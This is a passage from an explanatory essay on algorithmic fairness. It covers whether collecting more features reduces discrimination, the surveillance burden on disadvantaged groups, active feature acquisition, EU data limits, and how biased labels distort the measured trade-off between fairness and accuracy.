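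The study is good evidence for using more data in property assessment, but it tests the advice in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* less directly. The task is to predict a price rather than a category, and regressivity compares cheap homes with expensive ones instead of comparing error rates between protected groups. No argument like the one about R² applies to a gap in error rates, because a new feature can widen it.

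The starting points were also far from optimal. A model with three property characteristics leaves out a lot, and existing practice isn't much better. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models. About 98% of counties had regressive assessments between 2018 and 2023. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already predict well.

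The property tax appeals system is a counterexample. Homeowners can challenge assessments they think are too high. Between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes in Cook County, Illinois, appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually corrects a real mistake, so assessments become more accurate. But the corrections mostly lower taxes on expensive homes, so the system can also become more regressive. As with the 99% test, the new information is mainly about people who were already better off.

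### Evidence from classification

A direct test would measure a new variable, add it to a classifier and compare each group's error before and after. The case studies in the 2018 paper don't do this. Their closest result is discouraging, because using more words from the book reviews reduced overall error but not the gap between groups. Pfohl and colleagues came closer to a direct test with census data, where adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of insurance coverage for nearly every group. This shows that one feature can help many groups at once, but not that it narrows the gaps between them.

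Dutta and colleagues point to work on "active fairness", in which a decision-maker collects more features to make fairer decisions, and offer Theorem 3 as an explanation of its success. They compare it to a doctor who examines a patient more closely, or an employer who interviews an applicant before rejecting them. Unlike adding the same column to everyone's record, this approach lets the decision-maker focus on the people whose outcomes are hardest to predict. In the employer example, the employer would give the extra tests to group B rather than pay for a better test for group A.

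Chen and colleagues advise estimating the value of candidate features before collecting them for a large sample. Such a pilot study must report each group's error separately. If the employer looked only at overall error, it would prefer the 99% test (15.5%) to the two extra 70% tests (15.8%) and get a gap of 29 points instead of 11.6.

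## Who bears the burden of collecting more data?

When the employer gives extra tests only to group B, predictions for that group improve, but its members have to sit the tests. Chen and colleagues treat the cost of fairness as an investment in data, which suggests that the organisation pays. But the people who supply the data give up time and privacy, and they may belong to the group that fairness was supposed to help.

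### The surveillance objection

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, quote the 2018 paper's finding that "data collection is often a means to reduce discrimination without sacrificing accuracy". They grant that researchers who make this argument recognize that collecting data has a cost, but criticize them for treating that cost as necessary for fairness without asking whether the collection could itself be unfair.

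Chen, Johansson and Sontag argue that collecting data is often a form of surveillance, and that some groups in the United States have been surveilled far more than others. Their examples include Black activists from Martin Luther King to Black Lives Matter, Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and non-white Muslims since 2001. An organisation that gathers more data only about a disadvantaged group adds to this imbalance. Answering the same question can also be riskier for some people than for others. Transgender people, for instance, risk discrimination when they disclose their gender identity.

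Cooper had made much of this argument in *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020). Cooper writes that researchers carefully list their mathematical assumptions but seldom their normative ones, meaning assumptions about what is right or acceptable. Dutta and colleagues, for instance, proved under what conditions a new feature makes a group's outcomes easier to separate, but recommending that the feature be collected also assumes that collecting it is acceptable. Cooper suggests changing such assumptions to see whether the recommendation still holds, for example by setting a limit on surveillance and asking how much fairness is attainable within it.

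The objection applies more strongly to some of Chen and colleagues' recommendations than to others. They suggested finer job categories for everyone in the census data, and laboratory results for cancer patients of every ethnicity, which a hospital may already hold. The objection is much stronger when an organisation seeks out more people from one group. *Beyond Reasonable Doubt* (Bakker, Tu and colleagues, 2021) cites a news report that a Google contractor had targeted dark-skinned homeless people in Atlanta to gather images for facial recognition.

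### Do people want a closer look?

Dutta and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They accept that it may hold for surveillance of whole populations without consent, but point out that in hiring, lending and healthcare people come to the institution themselves, and would often rather have an interview or more tests than be turned away. They add that if extra hurdles for one group still seem unfair, the institution can collect the extra features from everyone.

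In the employer's example, 200 applicants in group B passed the original test and 200 failed. Suppose the employer offers them the two extra 70% tests and follows the majority of the three results, as before, but lets the first result stand for anyone who declines. Only the applicants who failed should accept. They have nothing to lose, while those who passed already have the job and could only lose it by taking more tests.

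| Extra tests for group B | People retested | Total error | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Optional | 200 | 25.8% | 15.3% | 36.3% |
| Compulsory | 400 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |

Error therefore falls only half as much when applicants are free to refuse further data collection as when it is compulsory, but suited applicants do better when they can refuse. The reply from Dutta and colleagues is convincing for people who would otherwise be rejected, but much less convincing for people who would be accepted anyway.

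It also depends on what happens to those who refuse. If the employer rejects anyone who declines the tests, consent means little to someone who needs the job. A lender with no such rule may still hold a refusal against applicants. Suppose it invites those without a credit history to show their phone bills. Once most reliable payers do so, the lender can infer that the rest are probably unreliable, and it can't tell who withheld their bills for privacy and who doesn't pay them.

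The argument from consent fails for tools like COMPAS, because defendants haven't applied for anything or asked for a prediction of reoffending.

The two sides disagree directly about lending. Cooper thinks collecting extra data from a disadvantaged group would almost certainly be unfair for mortgages, though perhaps tolerable in healthcare. But Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, cite a survey in which about one in seven American households had an unmet demand for small loans. Most of these households had regular incomes and typically paid their bills on time. Without a closer look, they would probably get no loan, so a blanket objection to asking for more data seems too strong.

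Asking everyone for the extra features is a weaker answer. The two extra tests would change no decisions in group A, so 400 people would take them needlessly, and group B's burden would be no lighter.

### Asking only while the decision is uncertain

Active feature acquisition is a way to ask for less. The decision-maker collects features one at a time and stops when the prediction is confident enough:

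1. A model estimates the probability of a positive outcome from whatever features are available so far.
2. If the estimate is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, the decision-maker stops and decides.
3. Otherwise, the decision-maker asks for the feature that seems most useful for this person.
4. The process repeats until the estimate crosses a threshold or no useful features remain.

Wider thresholds mean more questions, so an organisation can choose them to fit its budget.

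Suppose the employer wants to be at least 90% sure about each applicant. The original test is enough for group A. For group B, the employer keeps giving tests that are 70% accurate until one result leads the other by three. This takes 6.4 tests on average and leaves an error of 7.3%. Giving everyone in group B nine tests would take more testing and leave an error of almost 10%. The burden is uneven within group B, where more than a third of applicants finish after three tests but about one in six need more than nine.

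Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed this as an alternative to randomised corrections. One version gives each group its own fixed number of features, and the other lets the number vary from person to person, as above. They tested both on a Mexican survey of 70,305 households, where the task was to identify the poor, and on the Adult, German credit and heart disease datasets.

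They compared the methods under the same limit on the average number of features per person. When scores had to be calibrated and satisfy equal opportunity, fixed group budgets gave both groups lower false positive and false negative rates than randomising did on the Mexican and Adult data. Equalized odds could not be achieved on Adult, because no choice of group budgets and cut-offs gave white and non-white people the same false positive and false negative rates. On the other three datasets, group and individual budgets both achieved equalized odds with lower error rates than randomising over most of the range, and individual budgets tended to do best.

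The advantage comes from spending a limited budget better. If an organisation already has every feature for everyone, it can equalise errors this way only by ignoring some of its data on the better-served group, which is levelling down again.

### The same certainty for everyone

In *Fair enough* (2020), Bakker and some of the same coauthors had proposed a single set of thresholds for everyone. In the 2021 paper, they compare this approach to the standard of proof in criminal trials. They argue that the decision-maker should carry the burden of uncertainty and keep collecting evidence until every decision is equally likely to be wrong.

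If h is the model's probability for a person, Bakker and colleagues define that person's risk as 2h(1 − h). This is the chance of a mistake if the prediction were drawn at random with probability h. To give everyone the same risk β, the decision-maker stops when h reaches

1/2 ± 1/2 √(1 − 2β)

For β = 0.18, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9. If the probabilities are accurate and everyone stops exactly at a threshold, all groups have the same error rate, and the decision-maker doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. If the groups also have equal base rates, they have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

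In practice, people overshoot the thresholds, as group B did at 93%, or run out of features before reaching them. On the Mexican survey, the model classified only 75.9% of households correctly, even with all 99 features that Bakker and colleagues used. The thresholds narrowed the gap between rural and urban households well when the target was loose, but less well when it was strict. Overall, they gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than collecting the same number of features from everyone.

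Promising each person the same certainty can require more data. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves that reaching a given confidence on average never takes more features than requiring it for every prediction. The stricter rule makes the decision-maker keep collecting data on the hardest cases, even when each new feature adds little.

### Who answers more questions?

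In the Mexican survey, rural households bore the burden because they were harder to classify. With all the features, the model correctly classified 74.0% of rural households and 76.9% of urban ones. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that the same mechanism could increase the privacy burden on minorities, who often already face too much policing.

The choice of fairness criterion matters too. To equalise false negative rates when base rates differ, Bakker and colleagues set thresholds for each group at

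1/2 ± 1/2 √(1 − 4βμ)

where μ is the group's base rate and β is now the target false negative rate, calculated from probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. With a target of 0.2, a lender would need to be 86% sure about people in a group where 60% repay, but 94% sure where 30% repay. The group with fewer creditworthy members would have to answer more questions, even if each answer were equally informative in both groups. Equalising false positive rates would do the opposite.

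These methods barely account for the burden a question places on the person who answers it. Noriega-Campero and colleagues assign every feature the same cost and leave privacy costs to later work. Bakker and colleagues let costs differ between features but not between people, and set every cost to 1 in their experiments.

Cooper and Abrams criticise both choices. Personal burdens would be easy to add to the mathematics but harder to find out. An employer can't know that a question about gender identity is burdensome for a particular applicant without already knowing something about the answer.

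Cai and colleagues at least count what screening costs the lender. In their example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan takes $400 of that budget, and screening an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have good credit histories, and lending to each is worth $750 to society. The other eight have no credit history. Lending to half of them would be worth $1,000 each, and lending to the other half would be worth nothing, but the lender can't tell them apart without screening.

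Without screening, the lender gives all five loans to people with credit histories, for a total benefit of $3,750. If it screens the other eight and lends to the four good risks, the benefit is $4,000. Screening is worth an extra $250, or about $31 for each person screened. If the time and privacy each of them loses are worth more than that, society would be better off without screening. This is one way to put a number on Cooper and Abrams's question of how much surveillance is tolerable.

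Cai and colleagues also ran a simulation on the German credit data. They assumed that, before screening, a lender knew only how creditworthy non-homeowners were as a group. Each screening cost $100 out of a budget of $150,000. When at least $50,000 of the benefit had to come from loans to non-homeowners, screening raised the total benefit from $102,000 to $119,000. Only non-homeowners had to undergo screening, and the model didn't include any cost to them.

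Active acquisition also doesn't remove the need for complete records. Noriega-Campero and colleagues and Bakker and colleagues both trained their models on people with every feature recorded. Those people may have had no loan or job at stake, so the argument that applicants want a closer look doesn't apply to them. Bakker and colleagues similarly argue that the 2018 paper's advice to collect more training examples burdens group members who aren't themselves the subject of a decision.

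### Choosing samples without protected attributes

Fairness work can also increase the collection of protected attributes, because many methods require each person's sex or ethnicity. In *Fairness Without Harm*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) present a method for choosing new training examples that requires these attributes only for a small validation set, which is used to check the model during training.

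For each unlabelled example, the method estimates the outcome and, from that, how one training step on the example would change accuracy and fairness on the validation set. The organisation then obtains the true outcomes for the most promising examples, keeps those that still appear to help, and continues training. On CelebA, Pang and colleagues started with 2% of the training images and drew new ones from the rest. At similar accuracy, their models had smaller fairness gaps than models trained on randomly chosen additions. The method still worked when the validation set had only about 400 images.

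This protects one kind of information but doesn't settle who bears the burden. The method selects more people's records, not new features about them, and an organisation that doesn't know which groups these people belong to can't tell whether most of them come from one group.

### Legal limits in the European Union

Under Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. Bakker and colleagues argue that stopping thresholds put this principle into practice, though a stricter target error would justify collecting more. Extra tests that change no decisions in group A would be hard to justify. The original Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Amendments in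 force since 27 July 2026 extended the legal basis for such processing but kept the test of strict necessity (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). The Act's data-protection clause now refers to Article 4a instead of Article 10(5) (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendments also moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The permission covers only sensitive data used to address bias, so a lender that wants applicants' phone bills must still satisfy the GDPR.

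## What if the recorded labels are themselves biased?

Extra features help only if the outcomes they predict are recorded correctly. Chen and colleagues take the recorded outcomes as given, but records can contain label bias, meaning systematic errors that differ between groups. The Bayes-optimal classifier is optimal only for the recorded outcomes. If those are biased, a fairer classifier may look less accurate while making fewer real mistakes, in which case the measured loss of accuracy is an artefact of the biased labels.

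Suppose a company wants to predict which applicants are suited to a job and knows only whether each one has a certificate. In both group A and group B, half the applicants have the certificate, and 80% of those with it are suited, compared with 20% of those without. The company learns from managers' past ratings, which are right for group A. In group B, the managers rated half of the suited people as unsuited.

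The records therefore show only 40% of group B's certificate holders and 10% of its other applicants as suited. Both figures are below half, so the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the records rejects everyone in group B. Judged by the records, it is wrong about 25% of the group, but it is actually wrong about 50%.

Now suppose the company must satisfy equal opportunity. In group A it accepts the certificate holders, who make up 80% of the suited people. Certificate holders also make up 80% of the people on record as suited in group B, so accepting them in both groups meets the requirement. The table assumes the groups are equally large.

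| Rule | Error, group A | Group B, on the records | Group B, in truth | Overall, on the records | Overall, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records | 20% | 25% | 50% | 22.5% | 35% |
| Equal opportunity | 20% | 35% | 20% | 27.5% | 20% |
| Equalized odds | 30% | 35% | 20% | 32.5% | 25% |

An auditor who had only the records would conclude that equal opportunity lowers accuracy by 5 points. It really raises accuracy by 15.

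### When a fairness constraint finds the right rule

Real datasets rarely contain both biased and correct labels, so Wick, Panda and Tristan used simulation in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They generated a version of the COMPAS data in which the correct labels didn't depend on the protected attribute, then added label bias. They trained classifiers that differed only in how strongly the training enforced fairness. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the correct ones.

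The result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups' true rates are equal, because any difference in a classifier's positive rates must then be a mistake. Wick and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the assumption doesn't guarantee the result, since a classifier that guesses at random is also fair. The NeurIPS 2019 reviewers found the idea more interesting than the experiments, and accepted the paper although they were still dissatisfied with the execution.

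Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved when a fairness constraint leads to the truly optimal classifier. They assume that this classifier accepts the same share of both groups and has the same error rate e in both, with its mistakes spread evenly. The two groups therefore have equal true base rates. Group B makes up a share r of the population, and a share ν of its true positives appear in the records as negatives, whatever their features. With unlimited data, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the records is the truly optimal one if

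(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2ν) − e] > 0

For the company, e is 0.2 and ν is 0.5, so the condition holds if group B is less than three-quarters of the applicants.

The proof has two parts. First, the managers overlooked suited people at the same rate with and without the certificate, so the errors don't change the share of recorded positives that the right rule accepts, and the rule still passes the fairness test. Second, the company can't reject everyone in group B without also rejecting everyone in group A, where the records are good and the mistakes would show. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and e is below 1/3, these two facts are enough to find the right rule, however many of B's positives have the wrong label.

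Equalized odds does less well. When the company accepts group B's certificate holders, the group's apparent false positive rate is 40%, compared with 20% for group A, because many of the people it accepts who are recorded as unsuited are really suited. The company can make the rates match only by adding random mistakes in group A, as the last row of the table shows.

Blum and Stangl also consider correcting the data directly. If the company believes that the groups have equal base rates, it can count each recorded positive in group B three times, which restores the base rate to 50%. Most certificate holders are then recorded as suited, so the ordinary most accurate rule accepts them. This correction can fail when the records also leave out some of group B's true negatives, but equal opportunity can still succeed.

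### Missing people

Some records are biased because of who is in them. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The administration's system disproportionately flagged people without Dutch nationality. Its data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more willing to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same offence.

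Blum and Stangl model this kind of bias by deleting some of group B's positives at random. Equal opportunity and equalized odds can still lead to the right rule, but Blum and Stangl show that demographic parity can't. Suppose the features predict perfectly, half of each group is positive, and half of group B's positives are missing. The right rule then accepts half of group A but only a third of the people left in group B's records, which violates parity.

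They call demographic parity inadequate for label bias too, but it works in the company example. Half of each group has a certificate, so accepting everyone who has one satisfies parity, and this is the most accurate rule that does, under the same condition on group B's size. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give general conditions under which demographic parity recovers the right rule, and these also hold in Blum and Stangl's example of missing positives. Both results can be right only if parity in that example is measured over the whole population instead of the surviving records.

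This suggests a practical remedy, because an organisation often knows the features of many people whose outcomes it doesn't know. Wick and colleagues' training method penalises differences between groups in the average prediction for these unlabelled people. They report that it can overcome selection bias in the labelled data, which other fairness methods could not do.

### When the constraint fails

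If group B made up 80% of the company's applicants, the most accurate rule satisfying equal opportunity on the records would reject everyone in both groups. Its error on the records would be 30%, compared with 32% for the right rule, but its real error would be 50%. Group A would lose its good predictions without any benefit to group B.

The result also depends on managers overlooking suited people regardless of their features. If managers had overlooked the same number of people, but only among certificate holders, holders would make up 60% of group B's recorded positives instead of 80%. If the groups were the same size, the company would then satisfy equal opportunity most accurately by accepting all of group B's certificate holders and a random three quarters of group A's. Group A's error rate would rise from 20% to 27.5%.

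Borderline cases cause another problem. Suppose the company has a detailed score instead of a certificate, and people's true chances of being suited are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Managers again rated half of group B's suited people as unsuited, so the rule that is most accurate on the records still rejects the whole group. Equal opportunity now leads to a cut-off of 2/3 in both groups, although 1/2 would be the most accurate. Group B's real error falls from 50% to 28%, near the minimum of 25%, but group A's rises from 25% to 28%.

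Sharma and Deshpande prove a weaker guarantee that covers this situation. They compare the fair classifier with an ideal one that may decline to decide uncertain cases, and show that under suitable conditions the two agree whenever the ideal one makes a decision. In the company's case, the fair classifier then makes the right decision for people whose true chance is below 1/3 or above 2/3.

They also study bias that accumulates, for instance as data pass through several biased stages. Suppose each of three stages in the certificate example turned half of group B's remaining recorded positives into negatives. By Blum and Stangl's condition, equal opportunity would then lead to the right rule only if group B made up less than 43% of the applicants.

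The most serious difficulty is that the records may be right. If only 40% of group B's certificate holders and 10% of its other applicants really were suited, the company would have exactly the same data. Equal opportunity would then raise group B's real error from 25% to 35%.

### Can the records reveal their own bias?

Favier and colleagues work out which explanations a dataset can rule out. Suppose the groups have equal true base rates, and label bias depends only on a person's true outcome and group. The shared base rate must then lie, for each group, between

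1 − (share on record as negative) / (highest such share at any feature value)

and

(share on record as positive) / (highest such share at any feature value)

For the company, these limits are 37.5% and 62.5% in group A, and about 17% and 62.5% in group B. The ranges overlap, so the records fit a shared base rate anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. If the ranges didn't overlap, at least one of the company's assumptions would have to be wrong.

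In one of Chen, Johansson and Sontag's examples, every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. This rules out label bias among men, so their true base rate is the recorded one, 5/7. Women's true base rate is at most 15/37, so the two groups' true base rates can't be equal.

But the same data are also exactly consistent with label bias. At each level of education, women's rate of positive labels is two-thirds of men's. That would happen if men and women with the same education had the same true rate of positives and a third of the women's positives had been recorded as negatives. Favier and colleagues show that when one such explanation fits, many different amounts of bias usually fit too, and each may call for a different cut-off. Choosing among these amounts takes knowledge from outside the dataset.

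Tests on artificial data can't reveal which kind of bias is present in a real set of records either, but they help to check a method. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) adds known biases to data and examines how well fairness methods handle them, with one of Blum and Stangl's results as a case study. An analyst can learn from this which method suits which kind of bias.

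### Ideal distributions

Dutta and colleagues argue that accuracy on a biased dataset is the wrong standard. Their Theorem 2 concerns two groups whose outcomes are not equally easy to separate, and the rule that keeps the better-served group's best classifier and satisfies equal opportunity by changing only the other group's cut-off. According to the theorem, there is always an "ideal" distribution of features for the worse-served group on which this rule is both fair and as accurate as possible.

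In Dutta and colleagues' exam example, people with positive outcomes score 4 on average in both groups. Those with negative outcomes average 1 in the worse-served group and 0 in the other. A shared cut-off of 2 raises the worse-served group's error from 6.7% to 9.1%. To construct the ideal distribution, Dutta and colleagues lower the average of 1 to 0. The two groups then have identical score distributions, and a cut-off of 2 is optimal for both, with an error of 2.3%.

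In the company's case, group B's suited applicants really are suited, so correcting the labels reveals mistakes the company is already making. Dutta and colleagues instead assume the labels are right and change the scores. A school that used the cut-off of 2 today would still be wrong about 9.1% of the worse-served group. The 2.3% applies only to the scores that group would have had in a fairer world.

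The existence of an ideal distribution also doesn't show that it represents that world. The construction starts from the fair rule and finds scores that make it optimal, but the same can be done for unfair rules. For instance, if the averages were 2 and 4, a cut-off of 3 would be optimal. Dutta and colleagues note that ideal distributions aren't unique without further assumptions, and suggest choosing one close to the real data.

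Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) develop this suggestion in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*. Under their stricter definition, a distribution is ideal only if the optimal classifier is exactly fair however the two kinds of mistake are weighted. They point out that Dutta and colleagues' approach can't guarantee this, because it equalises an approximation to the error rates. For normally distributed scores, they reduce the definition to a few equations and show how to find the nearest ideal distribution.

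In the exam example, if only the worse-served group's distribution changes, their formula gives averages of about 0.82 and 4.18 and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.84. The optimal cut-off for the group is then 2.5, the same as on the real data. With Dutta and colleagues' ideal distribution, it is 2. Both distributions meet the stricter definition, but a real applicant who scores 2.2 would be rejected under the first cut-off and accepted under the second.

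The 2025 paper also proposes measuring bias in the data by the distance to the nearest ideal distribution. But for normally distributed scores, its conditions for equal opportunity require the groups to have equal base rates. If a disease really is more common in one group, that difference would count as bias in the data. The distance measures how far the data are from meeting a fairness criterion, so it can be above zero even when the data are accurate.

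### Is the trade-off circular?

Cooper and Abrams, who objected to the burden of data collection, also argue that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is circular. Researchers turn to fairness because past discrimination has distorted the data, then measure accuracy against the same data. Cooper and Abrams call this "effectively positioning fairness in trade-off with unfairness" and add that it favours already privileged groups. They give the example of American lenders refusing loans to qualified Black applicants, who appear in the data as likely defaulters.

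Poe and El Mestari (2023) take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the trade-off between statistically accurate outcomes and similar outcomes across groups is an independent, external constraint, and that failing to understand this has led to fallacious reasoning in the field.

The charge of circularity is strongest when the label is somebody's past decision, such as a manager's rating, and weaker when it is an event that people record reliably. The 2018 paper's hospital study predicted death in hospital, and a clerk's prejudice is unlikely to change whether the records list a patient as dead. If notes are less informative about some patients, the model makes more real mistakes about them, and making its predictions worse for everyone else adds more mistakes. The employer whose test was right for 90% of one group and 70% of the other faced the same conflict between fairness and accuracy,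 even though the labels were perfectly accurate.

An accurate record can still be the wrong thing to predict. If patients in one group go home to die more often than others, deaths in hospital understate how ill that group was. If one group receives worse care, its higher death rate is real, but a model that learns from it predicts the effects of that care along with the illness. Wick and colleagues make a similar point about COMPAS, where the records of reoffending cover only two years and miss undetected crimes.

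A well-known case of a badly chosen outcome comes from American health care. As Favier and colleagues recount, Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that Black patients were sicker on average than white patients to whom a widely used algorithm had given the same risk score. The algorithm used the cost of care as a measure of need, but less money had historically gone to Black patients than to white patients with the same needs. The cost figures could therefore have been accurate and still understated Black patients' needs. Favier and colleagues add that equalising the rate of positive labels wouldn't be enough to correct such data, because the labels have to change for the right patients.

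### What new features can and cannot do

Better features sometimes protect a classifier from biased labels. If a share ν of group B's true positives are on record as negatives, a person looks more likely than not to be positive only when their true chance is above

1 / (2(1 − ν))

When ν is 0.4, this cut-off is 83%, so the company would reject group B's certificate holders, whose true chance is 80%. If it replaced the certificate with a test that split applicants into those with a 90% chance and those with a 10% chance, it would accept the right ones despite the bias.

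Once ν reaches 0.5, no feature can help in this way, because even someone who is certainly suited has at most an even chance of a positive label. Missing records are less of a problem. Blum and Stangl point out that if the features fully determine the outcome, deleting some positives doesn't mislead an ordinary learner with enough data, because the remaining positives still show where the boundary is.

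Adding features can also do harm. Suppose the company's classifier can't use group membership. Across the two equally large groups, 60% of certificate holders are recorded as suited, so the classifier accepts all of them, which is the right rule. The company then adds applicants' neighbourhoods, which reveal their group. The classifier can now predict the managers' ratings better by rejecting everyone in group B.

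| Measure | Certificate only | With neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error on the records | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Gap between groups on the records | 15 points | 5 points |
| Real overall error | 20% | 35% |
| Real gap between groups | 0 points | 30 points |

Measured against the recorded labels, the new feature improves both accuracy and fairness, as Chen and colleagues hoped better data would, but in reality it makes both much worse. Even a pilot study that reported each group's error separately would support adding it. Dutta and colleagues count a feature as useful if it adds information about the outcome. Their test has the same weakness because it assumes that the labels are true.

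The company would learn more by measuring the outcome again than by measuring another feature. If it gave 100 of group B's certificate holders a trial, regardless of their past ratings, about 80 would turn out to be suited, twice as many as the records suggest. A hospital could similarly compare patients' costs with direct measurements of their health. Such checks need far fewer people than a new training set, but someone has to decide what counts as being suited or needing care.
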